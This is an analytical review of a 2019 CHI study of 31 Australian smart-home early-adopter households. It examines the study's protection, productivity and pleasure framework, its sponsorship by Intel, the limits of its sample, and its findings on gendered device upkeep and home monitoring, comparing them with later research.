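# "Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home": the 2019 study of Australian early adopters by Yolande Strengers and co-authors

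## How was the study made, and whom did it include?

*Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* (2019) is a research paper about 31 Australian households that were early adopters of smart home technology, meaning they took it up before most people did. A smart home here has networked devices that people can automate or control remotely or by voice. Yolande Strengers, Jenny Kennedy, Paula Arcari, Larissa Nicholls and Melissa Gregg wrote the paper. They wanted to know what these households hoped to get from devices such as voice assistants, networked cameras and app-controlled lights, and how men and women differed in using the equipment and keeping it running.

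The paper appeared at the CHI conference in Glasgow in May 2019. SIGCHI's *CHI 2027* describes CHI as the premier international conference of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design them better. According to ACM's *Proceedings of the 2019 CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2019), the organisers accepted 703 of the 2,958 papers submitted that year. SIGCHI's *CHI 2019 Best Papers & Honourable Mentions* (2019) lists this paper as one of 29 that won a Best Paper award.

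Four of the authors were academics in Melbourne. Strengers, who led the work, had moved from RMIT University to Monash University by the time the paper was published. Kennedy, Arcari and Nicholls were at RMIT. Gregg worked for Intel, the American chip maker, which helped pay for the research.

Strengers and colleagues began from the observation that fewer people were buying smart home devices than the industry had expected, and that women seemed less interested than men. *Exploring the role of energy management in the smart home adoption process* (Sanguinetti, Karlin and colleagues, 2018) also reported that adoption was lagging behind expectations. The usual explanations were glitchy or incompatible devices, price, and doubt about whether anybody needed them. Strengers and colleagues add that a smart home tends to have one technical "guru", commonly a man, who brings in the devices and looks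 after them, and that others in the home have limited interest in them.

They base the claim about women on earlier household studies and give no ownership figures by sex. In a talk Herron covered in *Intel's In-House Gender Studies Scholar Melissa Gregg Says Women Should Be Designing*, Gregg cited a poll in which 30 percent of women said they were "not likely" to install smart home devices. Herron gives no matching figure for men, so the poll as reported can't establish a gap between women and men.

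### From home cooling to the 3Ps

The Australian Research Council (ARC), the national research funder, paid for the fieldwork through an early-career award to Strengers. The fieldwork did not start as an Intel project. The public entry for the grant, ARDC's *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award*, lists $370,000 in funding from 2015 to June 2018 for research on how automated home cooling was entering Australian household life and how it might affect energy use. The summary does not mention gender, protection, productivity or pleasure.

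In practice the project ranged more widely. Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *The 3Ps*, list three parts: an analysis of over 200 articles and marketing materials about smart homes, visits to the 31 households, and interviews with 14 people who worked in the industry. (The slides of a talk by Strengers, *Saving energy in the smart home*, put the number of articles at 272.)

The argument about gender first came from the analysis of articles. Early in the project, *Smart homes promise to end the wife drought*, published in The Conversation, used that analysis to argue that the smart home "is primarily envisioned by and for men", with cooking, cleaning and laundry almost absent. Strengers and Nicholls (2018), in *Aesthetic pleasures and gendered tech-work in the 21st-century smart home*, then added evidence from the household visits and concluded that men did most of the work of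 researching, updating and maintaining the devices. The team therefore held its view of whom the smart home served before it wrote anything for Intel, which makes it less likely that the view came from the sponsor. It also means that the researchers began the Intel analysis expecting to find men in charge of the technology.

Intel had reasons of its own to be interested. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that the company had a Smart Home Group, that its people had spent years going into thousands of homes to look for "pain points", and that it was trying to speed up the move to smart devices. Intel also had a long-term vision of "ambient computing" for the home, meaning computing that sits in the surroundings and doesn't need a person at a screen. The vision had three central concepts, which the authors call the 3Ps:

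- Protection covers the safety of the home and the people in it. Smart locks and livestream cameras belong here.
- Productivity is about the work of running a household, and the typical device is a voice assistant such as Google Home or Amazon's Alexa.
- Pleasure takes in fun and atmosphere: coloured mood lighting, automated water features, connected entertainment.

Intel commissioned RMIT to reanalyse the household material using these three concepts, and funded the work with what the authors call a "generous gift". One stated objective was to prepare "Intel-relevant ethnographic insights" for the company's designers, developers and marketers. The four academics alone wrote the resulting September 2018 report, in which they thanked Gregg for her insights. The CHI paper followed eight months later, with Gregg as fifth author.

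Strengers and Nicholls had interviewed the households for the ARC project before the new analysis sorted that data under Intel's headings. A reader of the CHI paper alone could miss this, because the authors write there that their method let them explore people's lives "in relation to" Intel's vision, which suggests that the vision guided the visits. The matching sentence in the 2018 report lacks that phrase, and the report's introduction gives the order clearly.

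According to the researchers, the 3P headings and the findings influenced each other. They first coded the transcripts by looking for the participants' own interpretations of life with the devices, then sorted the themes into the 3Ps and let the participants' words define what each P meant. They went back and forth between the framework and the data several times. There is some evidence that this made a difference. For instance, householders rarely used the word "protection", and the researchers came to describe that category largely in terms of care.

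Still, a procedure like this can change what a category contains much more easily than it can show that the category was a mistake. The team kept a separate heading for whatever the 3Ps failed to capture, and in 2018 Strengers and colleagues reported that the benefits of smart homes for people with disabilities "are not adequately captured by the 3Ps". The CHI paper nonetheless places Rachel, a disabled woman living alone, under productivity. Intel had also drawn on the authors' earlier research, among many other sources, in forming the 3Ps, so a good fit between the categories and these authors' interviews supports the categories less than it would if Intel had developed them independently of that research.

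Gender is more prominent in the 2019 paper than in the 2018 report. The 2018 report's coding aims cover the 3Ps, voice assistants, and anything left over. In 2019, Strengers and co-authors added "gender differences and dynamics within households" as a separate aim and described the voice assistants as "gendered". The 2018 report had already drawn conclusions about men and women, so the difference may be partly in how they described their method and only partly in what they did.

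### The visits and the view of gender

Digital ethnography is the close study of how people live with digital technology, usually by observing and talking with them where they use it. It does not aim for a representative sample. Strengers described this in her slides as "depth not breadth".

Strengers, Nicholls or both made each visit, which lasted one to two and a half hours. They held a loosely structured interview with whichever members of the household were available, and children joined in at 11 homes. The residents then led a tour of their technology while the researchers took photographs. A questionnaire collected details such as age and income. Professional transcribers typed up the recordings, and the team coded the transcripts by theme, tagging passages about the same idea and then comparing the passages under each tag.

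The researchers did not fully audit the products in each home or use logs of how they were used. Their evidence about who reset the router, or how many hours someone spent on it, therefore comes from what people told the researchers who visited.

The team also wrote up 12 households as case studies, four each for protection, productivity and pleasure. Much of the argument relies on these cases. Strengers and colleagues note that some reflect broader trends in the sample, while others are isolated examples chosen for their unusual perspective.

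The authors interpret all of this using a performative view of gender, which they take from Judith Butler, Judy Wajcman, Jennifer Rode and other scholars. On this view, masculinity and femininity are things people continually act out, including in how they deal with technology, rather than fixed traits. The authors contrast this approach with a habit Rode had criticised in computing research, where men's use of technology is treated as normal and researchers ask how women might "catch up".

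The choice affects what counts as a finding. If a father says he checks a camera to see whether the dogs are all right, the researchers interpret this as performing a caring kind of masculinity, a description he might or might not recognise. The view also naturally raises the question of how a device's design invites some performances and discourages others, which a designer can act on. It does little to show how common any of these performances are.

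### Who the households were

Some definitions of the smart home in the literature require only remote control of lights, heating or alarms, while others require a house that responds to its occupants' needs. The researchers left the definition to the participants. Anyone could join who lived with automation technology and smart appliances, or who thought of their home as smart, provided the household included an adult. Two of the 31 households listed only a robot vacuum cleaner, while others lived in large houses with professionally installed systems that controlled the lighting, security, climate and garden irrigation.

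The team recruited participants through technology forums and events, a project website, social media, press and radio, advertisements, referrals from smart home professionals, and the researchers' personal and professional networks. Each household received a AU$50 supermarket voucher. Several of these routes were likely to reach enthusiasts, and the sample reflects this. Most households had at least one adult, usually a man, who worked in technology or engineering, and a few people worked in the smart home business. The researchers' personal networks may also have affected who took part. Going by the occupations in the 2018 report, six participants were academics or PhD students, four of them women.

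The households were also well off. Of the 24 that disclosed an income, 21 earned more than AU$104,100 a year, and 12 of those earned more than AU$156,000. As a rough comparison, the 2018 report says about 16 percent of Australian households earned over US$2,200 a week, which is close to AU$156,000 a year. Monash University's press release for the paper, *Future tech lacks female smarts*, overstates the participants' incomes by describing them in general as earning more than $156,000. Twenty-seven households owned their home and four rented. Nearly all the participants had a university degree, and most were between 35 and 54.

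A parallel project shows how much these early adopters differ from ordinary buyers. In a trial run by Strengers and Nicholls, 40 households in Victoria and South Australia received smart bulbs and plugs to install themselves. Strengers reports that about a quarter never tried to install them, a quarter tried and failed, a quarter got them working but then stopped using them, and only the remaining quarter were actively using them.

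The 42 interviewees, 25 men and 17 women, came from the 31 households. The researchers had expected more men, because it was mostly men who volunteered and who had brought the technology home. To offset this, they encouraged women to take part and deliberately recruited three who had set up their own systems. This was sensible because the study would otherwise have had even less evidence about women who run the technology, but it means the sample can't be used to estimate how many such women there are.

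Most participants lived in heterosexual couples, and the authors limit their claims about gender accordingly. The count below shows how many of those couples had both partners interviewed. It is based on the 2018 report, which names the interviewees in every household.

| Household | Number | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple, both partners interviewed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
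| Couple, only the man interviewed | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Couple, only the woman interviewed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One adult, with or without children | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Two men sharing a home | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 25 | 17 |

Only 11 households have two named interviewees, and one of those is the pair of male housemates. The researchers interviewed just one partner in most of the couples (15 of 25), and nearly three times out of four it was the man. Strengers and colleagues say they included all the adults where possible, and that interviewing people together encouraged them to reflect on their different gendered roles.

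Two adults took part in each of the four case studies of pleasure, but only one did in each of the four on protection. One of these was a man who lived alone, and in the other three homes the partner did not take part. Their absence matters most for protection because one person may be watching another through a camera. The 2018 report's list of case studies marks these partners "not interviewed", while the CHI paper's list has only "& partner".

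This also matters for the opening puzzle, because households that have bought the technology cannot directly explain why others haven't. The closest this sample has to reluctant users are the partners of enthusiasts, who live with devices somebody else chose. In 11 homes, the woman in that position did not give an interview.

Intel's influence on the study is harder to judge. Intel hoped to sell into this market, paid for the analysis, and had an employee among the paper's authors. But the authors write that smart devices may be neither beneficial nor desirable in some homes, and that other solutions may suit people better. If the sponsorship affected the study, it probably did so through the choice of question. Both documents turn what the households said into advice for people who design and sell the devices, and the CHI paper treats wider uptake as a problem for designers to solve.

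The authors say that their findings "cannot be generalized", but in the same sentence they say that the findings indicate emerging gendered desires in Australia and "likely other advanced economies". Interviews with 31 households are not enough evidence for the second claim. They can establish that a certain way of living with the technology exists and describe it in detail, but only other studies could show whether it is common in Australia or elsewhere.

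## What did the households want from automation, and what did they get?

Householders talked about burglars, children, dogs and "peace of mind" more readily than about "protection".

### Protection

Tony comes closest to the customer a security company would expect. He is an academic who lives alone in inner Melbourne and travels a lot for work. When the camera by his front door detects movement, it sends him a text message and an email and uploads a minute or two of video. While he is away, his lights come on each evening at times that vary by up to 20 minutes either way, so that the house looks occupied. Tony expected a smart burglar to know this trick, and described it as "just reducing risk". He got reassurance, though his account doesn't show whether the lights ever deterred a burglar. He rejected smart locks because he thought someone could hack them over WiFi, and kept an ordinary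 lock and key.

Floyd, who works in information technology and has two children, randomised his lights too, but he worried more about the devices than about burglars. He feared that someone could find a loophole in a kettle's software and switch it on while it was dry, which might burn the house down. So he wiped his devices, loaded software that he controlled, and avoided products that depend on a manufacturer's servers. He wouldn't want an electronic lock without battery back-up, in case the power failed during a fire. He also feared that people could use smart devices in domestic abuse. As Strengers and colleagues point out, few buyers have the skills to take Floyd's precautions, so worries like his may keep other people from buying.

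Kirra, a former engineer, cares full time for her three children. Two of them have a condition with serious intellectual, physical and emotional effects, and they cannot regulate their body temperature. If a bedroom gets too hot or too cold, a monitor sets off flashing lights. Kirra preferred an alert to a thermostat that would correct the temperature automatically, because she wants to see what has happened before deciding what to do. A shower that works by a wave of the hand keeps the children from turning on the water, and helps her wash them now that they are "big and heavy". Another device regulates the water flow to prevent floods. Before she had these devices, the family kept all the bathrooms locked.

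The children gained some freedom and Kirra gained "huge peace of mind". Her household is probably the study's clearest example of getting what it wanted from automation. But she refused a voice assistant because she didn't want Google to know about the family's life.

*Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from interviews with five Chinese-speaking mothers. One mother went out to see a film after her daughter fell asleep. When she got an alert that the girl had left her bedroom, she spoke to her, then appeared on video, and then drove home. The researchers call this "monitored independence", in which the child spends more time away from the parent, who can still watch and step in. As in Kirra's home, the device raised the alarm and a person who knew the child decided what it meant.

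Strengers and colleagues use the term "careful surveillance" for watching children, pets or the home through devices as a way of caring for them. Their main example is David, a project manager with two dogs and two children aged 15 and 19. The dogs spend the day in the laundry, where David has installed a camera and, to keep them company, a television. He once went home to rescue them when a toy jammed the dog door.

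David also checks on his children when he and his wife are out. They know that cameras record the living areas, but not that he can watch from his phone. He hasn't given them the app because "they'd realise what functionality it has". If one of them claims to be studying, he can see whether the child is watching television. He often asks them what they have been doing when he already knows.

The researchers judged David's intentions to be "caring rather than sinister". David joked that he had "been known to spy on the children", and he pointed to the lack of cameras in the bedrooms as a sign that he was "not that controlling". The case study quotes nobody else in the family. Even if his intentions are kind, a 19-year-old might not accept the arrangement. The secrecy seems a bigger problem than the camera. David helps the dogs when he sees that they need it, but he is testing his children's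 honesty, and the test works only as long as they don't know how he checks.

Children who know about a camera can at least object to it. One boy in the study by Xiang and colleagues, which relied on mothers' accounts and did not interview the children, would turn his back on the camera, cover it or demand that his mother turn it off, and she sometimes did. David's children lack this way to negotiate.

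### Productivity

Much of what the researchers classed as productivity consists of small conveniences, such as voice-controlled lights, that save a little effort and that households come to expect. People who had got used to them doubted that they could live well without them. Kurt and Graham, the two housemates in the sample, missed their coloured lights when they travelled overseas. Missing a convenience shows that someone has formed a habit, but it is weaker evidence that the convenience made much difference to their life.

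Voice assistants also let people do two things at once. Angela, a single mother who runs an online company mostly from home, used Google Home to go through her day's schedule and to get an alert when the washing machine had finished. Her two sons added items to its shopping list, and she ordered from the list online.

For Johnno, an electrician, and his wife Lindy, productivity meant running the house on as little energy as possible. Sensors measured temperature, humidity and wind, and the windows and fans responded. Another turned off the heater when nobody was moving about. Johnno designed most of the controls himself because he found the ready-made products too inflexible.

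But he would not automate the blinds or the front door, because motors and remote controls use power too. "Why would you use electricity to open and close your blinds?" he asked. He wanted the WiFi router to turn itself off when the family went out. Lindy distinguished between "an automated house and a sustainable house", and they had tried to build a sustainable one.

The couple told the researchers that their electricity account was $600 in credit. Automation can explain only part of that. They also said that the building's design had reduced their need for heating, cooling and lighting by more than they had imagined, and the case study does not separate the effect of the sensors from that of the building.

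Rachel wanted much more automation than she had. She has a severe disability that makes small tasks exhausting, and she lives alone in social housing on between AU$13,000 and AU$20,800 a year. Carers come twice a day, and for eighteen months she had to sleep with her front door unlocked so they could get in. She no longer had to do this once she had an intercom with remote door entry, which let her see who was outside and let them in without getting up. She called smart home technology for disabled people "absolutely brilliant and invaluable".

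For Rachel, the main benefit was needing other people less. She said that being severely disabled means people "hover over you all the time", and she hoped technology would make her feel "less invaded". She thought automation could do most of what her carers did. She wanted to control her main lights, heating, curtains and bathroom fan herself, but she couldn't afford the equipment, and as a tenant she needed permission even for minor changes.

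Later evidence supports her view of what ordinary consumer devices can do. For *Mainstream Smart Home Technology–Based Intervention to Enhance Functional Independence* (2025), Ding, Morris and colleagues gave 17 powered-wheelchair users smart home products, installation and training. The participants worked on 127 everyday tasks, and by the end they could do alone 95 that had previously required partial or complete help from another person.

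The study had no comparison group, and participants chose from a list of tasks that such devices can handle, so the success rate is weak evidence about daily life as a whole. The equipment and installation cost US$3,308 per person on average, which would be at least a fifth of Rachel's yearly income. That figure excludes the occupational therapist, who visited each participant at home up to ten times. Rachel had designed her own system and arranged its installation, but many disabled people would need help like the therapist's.

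### Pleasure

Lighting gave people the most pleasure. Kurt had a strip light under his bed that came on slowly at daybreak, and his bedroom lights turned redder through the evening because he had heard that blue light was bad for sleep. Graham liked how "the house welcomes you" with soft lighting when you come home.

Kristi and Bill took this much further. Their friends and relatives call their new house in Sydney "the resort". It has a heated pool with a swim-up bar, a spa, window awnings that follow the sun, seven televisions and a home cinema whose seats move with the film. When Bill arrives home, the lights under the eaves come on and coloured lights shine on a fountain outside. The couple sometimes use the remote controls to play practical jokes. Kristi, a feng shui consultant, said that a smart home should reflect its owner's soul, and that theirs brought them closer to the surrounding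 nature. The house also has a room full of control equipment that has to stay at 25 degrees.

Ken and April, who have busy jobs in Sydney and two small children, enjoyed their gadgets partly because other people saw them. "It's a show-off factor as well, I guess," Ken said. He called Alexa their "best friend" and took it out onto the deck to stream music at parties. April liked to put music on as she came downstairs in the morning so the family could dance while making breakfast. They could operate their 19 automated blinds from bed, but Ken had not got voice control to work with the blinds' latest hub, an American test version. Other gadgets sat in storage because they were too difficult to use or the couple had never got round to them. These problems had not put them off, and they were about to move to a bigger smart home.

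When the team announced its 2018 report, it put showing off in the headline of an article for the general public, *One reason people install smart home tech is to show off* (Kennedy, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018). In the report itself, Strengers and colleagues attribute this motive to "several affluent households" with large, fully integrated systems. Showing off was a real source of pleasure, but only for this fairly small group.

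### Did it save time, money or energy?

Strengers and colleagues reported in 2018, without giving a count, that most households, when asked, did not think their smart technology saved them time or money overall. The researchers explained that any time people saved did not make up for the work of setting up and maintaining the equipment. Kurt thought that running a smart home was "not labour saving it's labour increasing", at least until the technology improved.

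This is arguably the most important result in the productivity category, yet Strengers and colleagues left it out of the main text of the 2019 CHI paper. They did write there that upkeep could undermine the benefits, but in the abstract they list "small conveniences", energy savings and multitasking as the benefits of productivity. Someone who read only that paper would get a more positive impression than most of the households gave.

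A small British trial helps explain how a device can save people effort without reducing the chore itself. Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, in *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, followed 10 households for 15 to 18 months, before and after they received robot vacuum cleaners. People spent 45 percent less time cleaning floors by hand once they had the robots. But the households cleaned their floors 32 percent more often, and total cleaning time, including the robot's, rose by 189 percent. The energy used for cleaning fell in some homes and rose in others. Ten homes are too few to generalize these percentages, but the researchers used diaries, smart plugs and app records, whereas the Australian team had only people's impressions of the time they saved.

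That difference matters even more for energy. Strengers and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the pursuit of pleasure undermines possible savings, and that energy use was "mostly increasing" in smart home households because people add devices to more rooms and activities, and many devices draw power constantly while they wait for commands. Bill, for example, had solar power and had automated some circuits to switch off, but he had so many appliances that his home was still less efficient than he wanted. Johnno and Lindy avoided the problem by doing without features that other households enjoyed.

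The interviews show that people wanted things that use energy, but not that consumption rose in most of the homes, because the team did not measure it before and after the devices arrived. The researchers also drew on earlier studies, several of them their own. Strengers, Hazas and colleagues later developed the argument in *Pursuing pleasance* (2020), which analyses articles about smart homes. "Pleasance" is their name for the industry's vision of a pleasurable home, which includes beauty, fun and convenience as well as "effortless energy-saving". They argue that smart thermostats and networked lights sold on this vision may encourage people to use more energy. That is a plausible account of how demand could grow, but it is based on the industry's promises rather than on measurements of household energy use.

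*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) describes two field experiments that randomly assigned households to have a smart thermostat installed. Over 18 months, the researchers found little evidence that the thermostats significantly changed energy use. This counts against the industry's promise of savings, but it also doesn't support the idea that smart devices generally increase energy use.

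Automation may do better at changing when people use electricity. Son, Graeber and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-related notifications in smart homes*, equipped eight homes in the Sacramento area with appliances that notified residents of how much they could save by waiting until after the expensive hours. With these prompts, 82 percent of washing, drying and dishwashing cycles ran off-peak, but the peak lasted only from 5 to 8 p.m., so most cycles would probably have fallen outside it anyway. Small payments also worked, with each extra dollar raising the rate at which people agreed to wait by 25 to 46 percent, depending on the appliance. Running a dishwasher later saves money and eases the load on the grid, but it doesn't reduce the amount of electricity used.

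### How well do the 3Ps fit?

Pleasure fits what people said fairly well, and so does protection if it includes care. Productivity is the weakest of the three categories because it has to cover saving effort, doing two things at once, cutting energy use and living with less help from carers. Johnno limited automation to be productive in his sense, while Rachel needed more of it to be productive in hers. A designer asked to make the home "more productive" would not know whose needs to meet.

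The categories also overlap, as the researchers acknowledge. They discuss Rachel's door entry under both protection and productivity. The shopping list that saved Angela work was something Ken played with "only to show off to people". The overlap does little harm unless someone treats the 3Ps as separate kinds of device.

The scheme's omissions are more serious. Strengers and colleagues conceded in the 2018 report that it falls short for disabled people, and Rachel's case shows why. She valued privacy and independence, and saving effort was partly a means to both. In the same report, they found that households wanted smart technology to make their homes more valuable and more desirable to others, which has no obvious place among the 3Ps.

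Comfort also has no category of its own among the three Ps. It is on F. K. Aldrich's widely used 2003 list of what people want from smart homes, "comfort, convenience, security and entertainment", which Strengers and colleagues cite. For *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues interviewed 21 Taiwanese families about what good energy use meant to them, and identified thrift, comfort, care, safety and enjoyment. Care and safety match protection, and enjoyment matches pleasure. Thrift and comfort would both have to go under productivity, although they often conflict. One husband capped the water heater at 42°C to avoid waste, but his wife found that cold and kept turning it up to 50°C. Because the families were talking about energy rather than gadgets in general, the study only partly tests Intel's scheme.

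The Australian households also wanted the equipment to keep working, whatever they had bought it for. Tony would have preferred to "hardwire everything". Kirra and David had wired much of theirs, and Kirra did not want her children's safety to depend on WiFi. Bill kept the alarm, lights, blinds and pool on independent systems so that if one failed, the others would still work. The researchers recorded most of these remarks as details of individual cases, but reliability came up under all three headings and arguably deserved its own.

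## What gendered patterns did the authors find, and do later studies agree?

In these households, it was mostly the men who kept the smart home equipment working. Strengers and colleagues treat this as one of three "design challenges" in the CHI paper. The other two are that smart devices give women few ways to express femininity, and that one member of a household may use the devices against the others. The evidence is good on who does the upkeep, mixed on what women want, and thin on threats inside the home. For those threats, the authors rely on other people's research.

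### Digital housekeeping

Digital housekeeping is the work of choosing, installing, updating and repairing a home's digital technology. Tolmie, Crabtree and colleagues (2007) introduced the term in *Making the Home Network at Home*, after four months of monthly visits to three British homes, each with at least one computing professional. They wanted to know how people fit this work around the rest of household life. In one home, the person installing a media computer planned to do it while the other adult was away, because it meant unplugging the television and moving things around the living room. They accepted that gender matters in home computing, but chose not to examine it.

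Kennedy, Nansen and colleagues argued in *Digital housekeepers and domestic expertise in the networked home* (2015) that this left out something important. They interviewed people in 22 Victorian households with high-speed broadband and looked for experts, meaning people who understood the systems, could explain them to others and used them with practised ease. Based on how participants described themselves and each other, 17 of the 29 men and boys were experts, compared with only 6 of the 28 women and girls. This count may partly reflect modesty or deference to a husband. Jenny Kennedy, who led the study, later co-wrote the CHI paper, so the two studies are not fully independent.

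Kennedy and colleagues also explain how the gap can grow. Other people leave the work to whoever finds it interesting. That person gets better at it and builds systems that nobody else can run. Jeremy, a university lecturer in network design, spent a night a week maintaining a home set-up that he kept partly to show his students. He sometimes announced that the family would have no internet for an hour.

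The early adopters in the 2019 study included men much like him. Gabriel, a systems architect with three children, spent up to 12 hours a week on his smart home. "When it doesn't work, it's me," he said, and he admitted that it took "way too much" of his time. Scott, an engineer, called electronics both his job and his hobby. His wife Lauren said he was "addicted" and that it gave him a lot of pleasure. Scott had once turned off all the lights at home from overseas for fun.

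Angela and Rachel were the notable exceptions. Angela found upgrades and troubleshooting "a pain", and she had spent time on support forums for every one of her devices. When she tried to learn more about saving and storing energy, the discussion got too technical, and she was "a bit put off" by forums where more men than women commented. The CHI paper attributes this sense of exclusion to "some women", but only Angela describes it in the 12 case studies.

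Strengers and colleagues recommend products that need less upkeep, and forums with guidelines and moderators that make women welcome. They argue that less upkeep would help the enthusiasts too, because frustration spoils the hobby.

They also suggest that digital housekeeping may draw men away from other chores, leaving more of the cooking and childcare to women. This is much less certain than the finding that men do most of the upkeep. Kennedy and colleagues had said only that it was "possible to speculate" about such an effect. The CHI paper's one household example is Johnno, the electrician, whose system reportedly took time from his other chores. But the case study of his home in the 2018 report by Strengers and colleagues mentions no neglected chores and describes him doing the dishes in the evening. Gabriel often tinkered while his wife and children were asleep, so some of his 12 hours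 probably replaced sleep or leisure. Nobody in the study kept a time diary.

The closest comparison is Aagaard's *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices* (2022). Aagaard visited 15 Danish households in late 2020 and interviewed 14 men and 12 women. Both partners took part in 12 of the 14 couples, a much higher share than in the Australian study. Men did most of the digital housekeeping, and in many homes all of it. Aagaard had not planned to study gender and identified it as a theme only during coding, which makes the agreement between the studies more convincing.

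However, Aagaard found nine of the households through Facebook groups for smart home users, where only men responded. The Australian team had also recruited through technology forums, so both studies were likely to find homes with a male enthusiast in charge. Researchers who compared 15 Danish front-runner households with 12 that were less interested in technology found clearer differences between men and women among the front-runners. Work may therefore be divided less sharply by gender in other homes than in those of early adopters.

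An Australian study found a similar pattern through interviews, card games and home tours in 24 households with solar panels and batteries. Men interpreted the energy data for everybody else and policed how others used power. These households had bought energy equipment rather than gadgets for fun, so the pattern isn't limited to hobbyists' lighting and voice assistants.

The Danish evidence is mixed on whether other chores suffer. Most of Aagaard's participants denied that the division of housework had changed. Erik thought the existing roles had become "more affirmed", since he had always looked after the technology and there was now more of it. But Adam had taken on more housework. He began watering the plants when sensors started sending him notifications, and he said he now loved vacuuming and mowing the lawn, which he did with robots. His wife Cecilie no longer watered the plants unless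 he told her they needed it.

Aagaard concludes that men spend less time on other household tasks as they do more digital housekeeping, but also says that so small a study cannot establish how much time men and women spent on either. The evidence supports only the second statement. *Australians are installing rooftop solar like never before*, an article in The Conversation that draws on interviews and focus groups with 55 Australian householders, also says it is too early to tell who carries the burden of looking after solar panels and batteries.

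### Expressing femininity

Most of the women in the 2019 study had little patience for technology that was glitchy or took up their time, and wanted it to "just work". Men wanted this too, but they were more likely to persist with a problem, and some enjoyed doing so. Ashley, a woman in the 2015 broadband study, similarly said, "I just want things to work." Her partner Riley had spent hours on internet forums choosing equipment.

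The women liked devices that helped them coordinate work, children and housekeeping, or that helped when guests came. They were also more enthusiastic about lighting, music and a relaxing atmosphere than about the rest of the smart home.

Strengers and colleagues attribute this pattern to what the devices let people express. The industry has long designed smart homes around security, entertainment and control. Mastering such a system lets a man show a skill that people associate with masculinity, but a woman gets no comparable reward for the same effort.

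The interviews also fit a simpler explanation, that people have less patience with equipment they didn't choose. In most couples, the man had brought the technology home. The women who had chosen their own put up with a lot. Rachel designed her whole system despite her disability, and Angela accepted that there would always be a "level of technical frustration". Researchers would need to study more women who had set up their own systems, and men whose partners had done the setup, to separate the two explanations.

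Men and women also describe the women in their homes differently. For *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020), Kraemer, Webb and colleagues asked 850 people in Britain about who in their home could set up a smart system. Male respondents said that 42 percent of the women they lived with who would not be running the system were uninterested in configuring it, compared with 29 percent according to female respondents. The men were also less likely to rate these women as both able and willing to do it (17 percent against 24).

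The men and women who answered were not each other's partners, and the women they described could be mothers, daughters or housemates, so some of the difference may be real. Kraemer and colleagues call their results exploratory. Still, their figures are a reason to be cautious about the 11 Australian couples in which the researchers interviewed only the man.

Sales and usage figures suggest that women's lack of interest is easy to overstate. In their 2018 article for the general public, Kennedy and colleagues cited US industry figures in which men made up 57 percent of smart home consumers, and they noted growing interest among women aged 18 to 35. Aagaard cites official Danish statistics in which almost two in three users were men. Men are the majority in both countries, but many women already buy or use these devices.

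A taste for atmosphere is not especially feminine either. Ken loved his LED lighting, and Scott had programmed warmer and cooler light around the house to make a "cosy corner". All the men in Aagaard's study designed lighting or music settings to some degree. One of them, Kasper, wondered whether his magenta-blue lamps came from his "feminine side". Gabriel liked using voice control while washing up because he didn't have to dry his hands.

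The authors can account for such cases because, on the performative view, men can act in ways that people regard as feminine. But that makes their advice less useful, since a designer would learn little more from "design for femininity" than from "people like pleasant lighting and hands-free controls."

Their more original proposal is to design for technical femininity, Jennifer Rode's term for ways of being feminine that include technical skill. Rode rejects the assumption that a woman who is good with technology must be behaving like a man. Kirra, the former engineer who chose alarms and sensors to keep her children safe, is probably the best example in the study, though the CHI paper does not apply the term to her.

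The uses that Strengers and colleagues suggest for such products, however, are mostly scheduling, multitasking and help with hosting. These features support women as mothers, carers and hosts, and require little technical skill. A product for technical femininity might instead address Kirra's complaint that installers and suppliers did little to help her understand her systems, even though she asked detailed questions.

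One objection to these examples is that tools built around the work women already do may make it easier for everyone to leave that work to women. Angela said household appliances had "just crammed more into our lives", and she worried that automation would "give us more time to do more". The authors connect this to the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's "time bind", in which women are expected both to run a household and to take a full part in paid work. Angela's view has some historical support. Aagaard cites Ruth Schwartz Cowan's account of how washing machines and vacuum cleaners raised standards of cleanliness and added to the housewife's responsibilities.

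Strengers and colleagues reply that designs should allow for many expressions of femininity and masculinity. In the 2018 report they had asked for technology that relieves women's double load "without framing domestic tasks as gendered" and moves homes towards a fairer division of work. This answers the objection in principle, but a calendar that helps one woman coordinate her family's week does nothing to get anyone else to share that work. The shopping list that Angela shares with her sons does only a little more.

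One of Aagaard's cases shows that a feminine design doesn't necessarily give women more control over the smart home. Markus wanted automated lighting and expected his partner to be sceptical, so he first bought a smart make-up mirror as a gift for the home. She accepted it quickly, "mainly because it has this makeup function", but nothing in Markus's account suggests that it gave her more say over the rest of the system. Some of the Danish couples called the need for a woman's approval the "wife acceptance factor", which mostly depended on whether she could tolerate how a device looked. Several of the Danish women liked many of their devices but said they wouldn't install any if they lived alone.

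### Threats inside the home

The authors use "care-full masculinity" to describe men looking after others through technology. The term combines technology, traditionally seen as masculine, with care, traditionally seen as feminine. Their main example is David, who checks on his dogs and children from his phone. They also include securing the house against intruders, which they compare to opening a door for one's partner.

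The phrase fits David's concern for his dogs, but it can make monitoring sound kinder than the people being watched might find it. Gabriel's front door opened with electronic cards, so he could see who had come in and when. "Is it Big Brother? I don't think so," he told the researchers, adding that he looked out of interest and then forgot about it. The CHI paper treats his monitoring as masculine care, but Gabriel described curiosity, and his wife was not there to say how she felt about it.

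The authors also warn that smart home technology could enable domestic abuse. One person, usually a man, installs the system and knows what it can do. He can then track everyone else's movements at home or restrict what they can use. If he is abusive, he can use that power to frighten or control his partner. Strengers and colleagues say they base this warning on a "logical extension" of their findings, "not directly through examples from our households". For the link to abuse, they cite research on domestic abuse and press reports, although some participants, such as Floyd, had raised the danger themselves.

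The study doesn't report any actual abuse, but we can infer very little from this. People who volunteer to show researchers round their home are unlikely to be hiding violence there, and someone afraid of a partner would hardly say so in a joint interview. The argument works reasonably well as advice to designers, who have good reason to prevent secret monitoring even if few people would misuse it, but it can't show how often control turns into abuse. The authors also suggest that growing awareness of these dangers may be slowing sales, but they offer no evidence for this.

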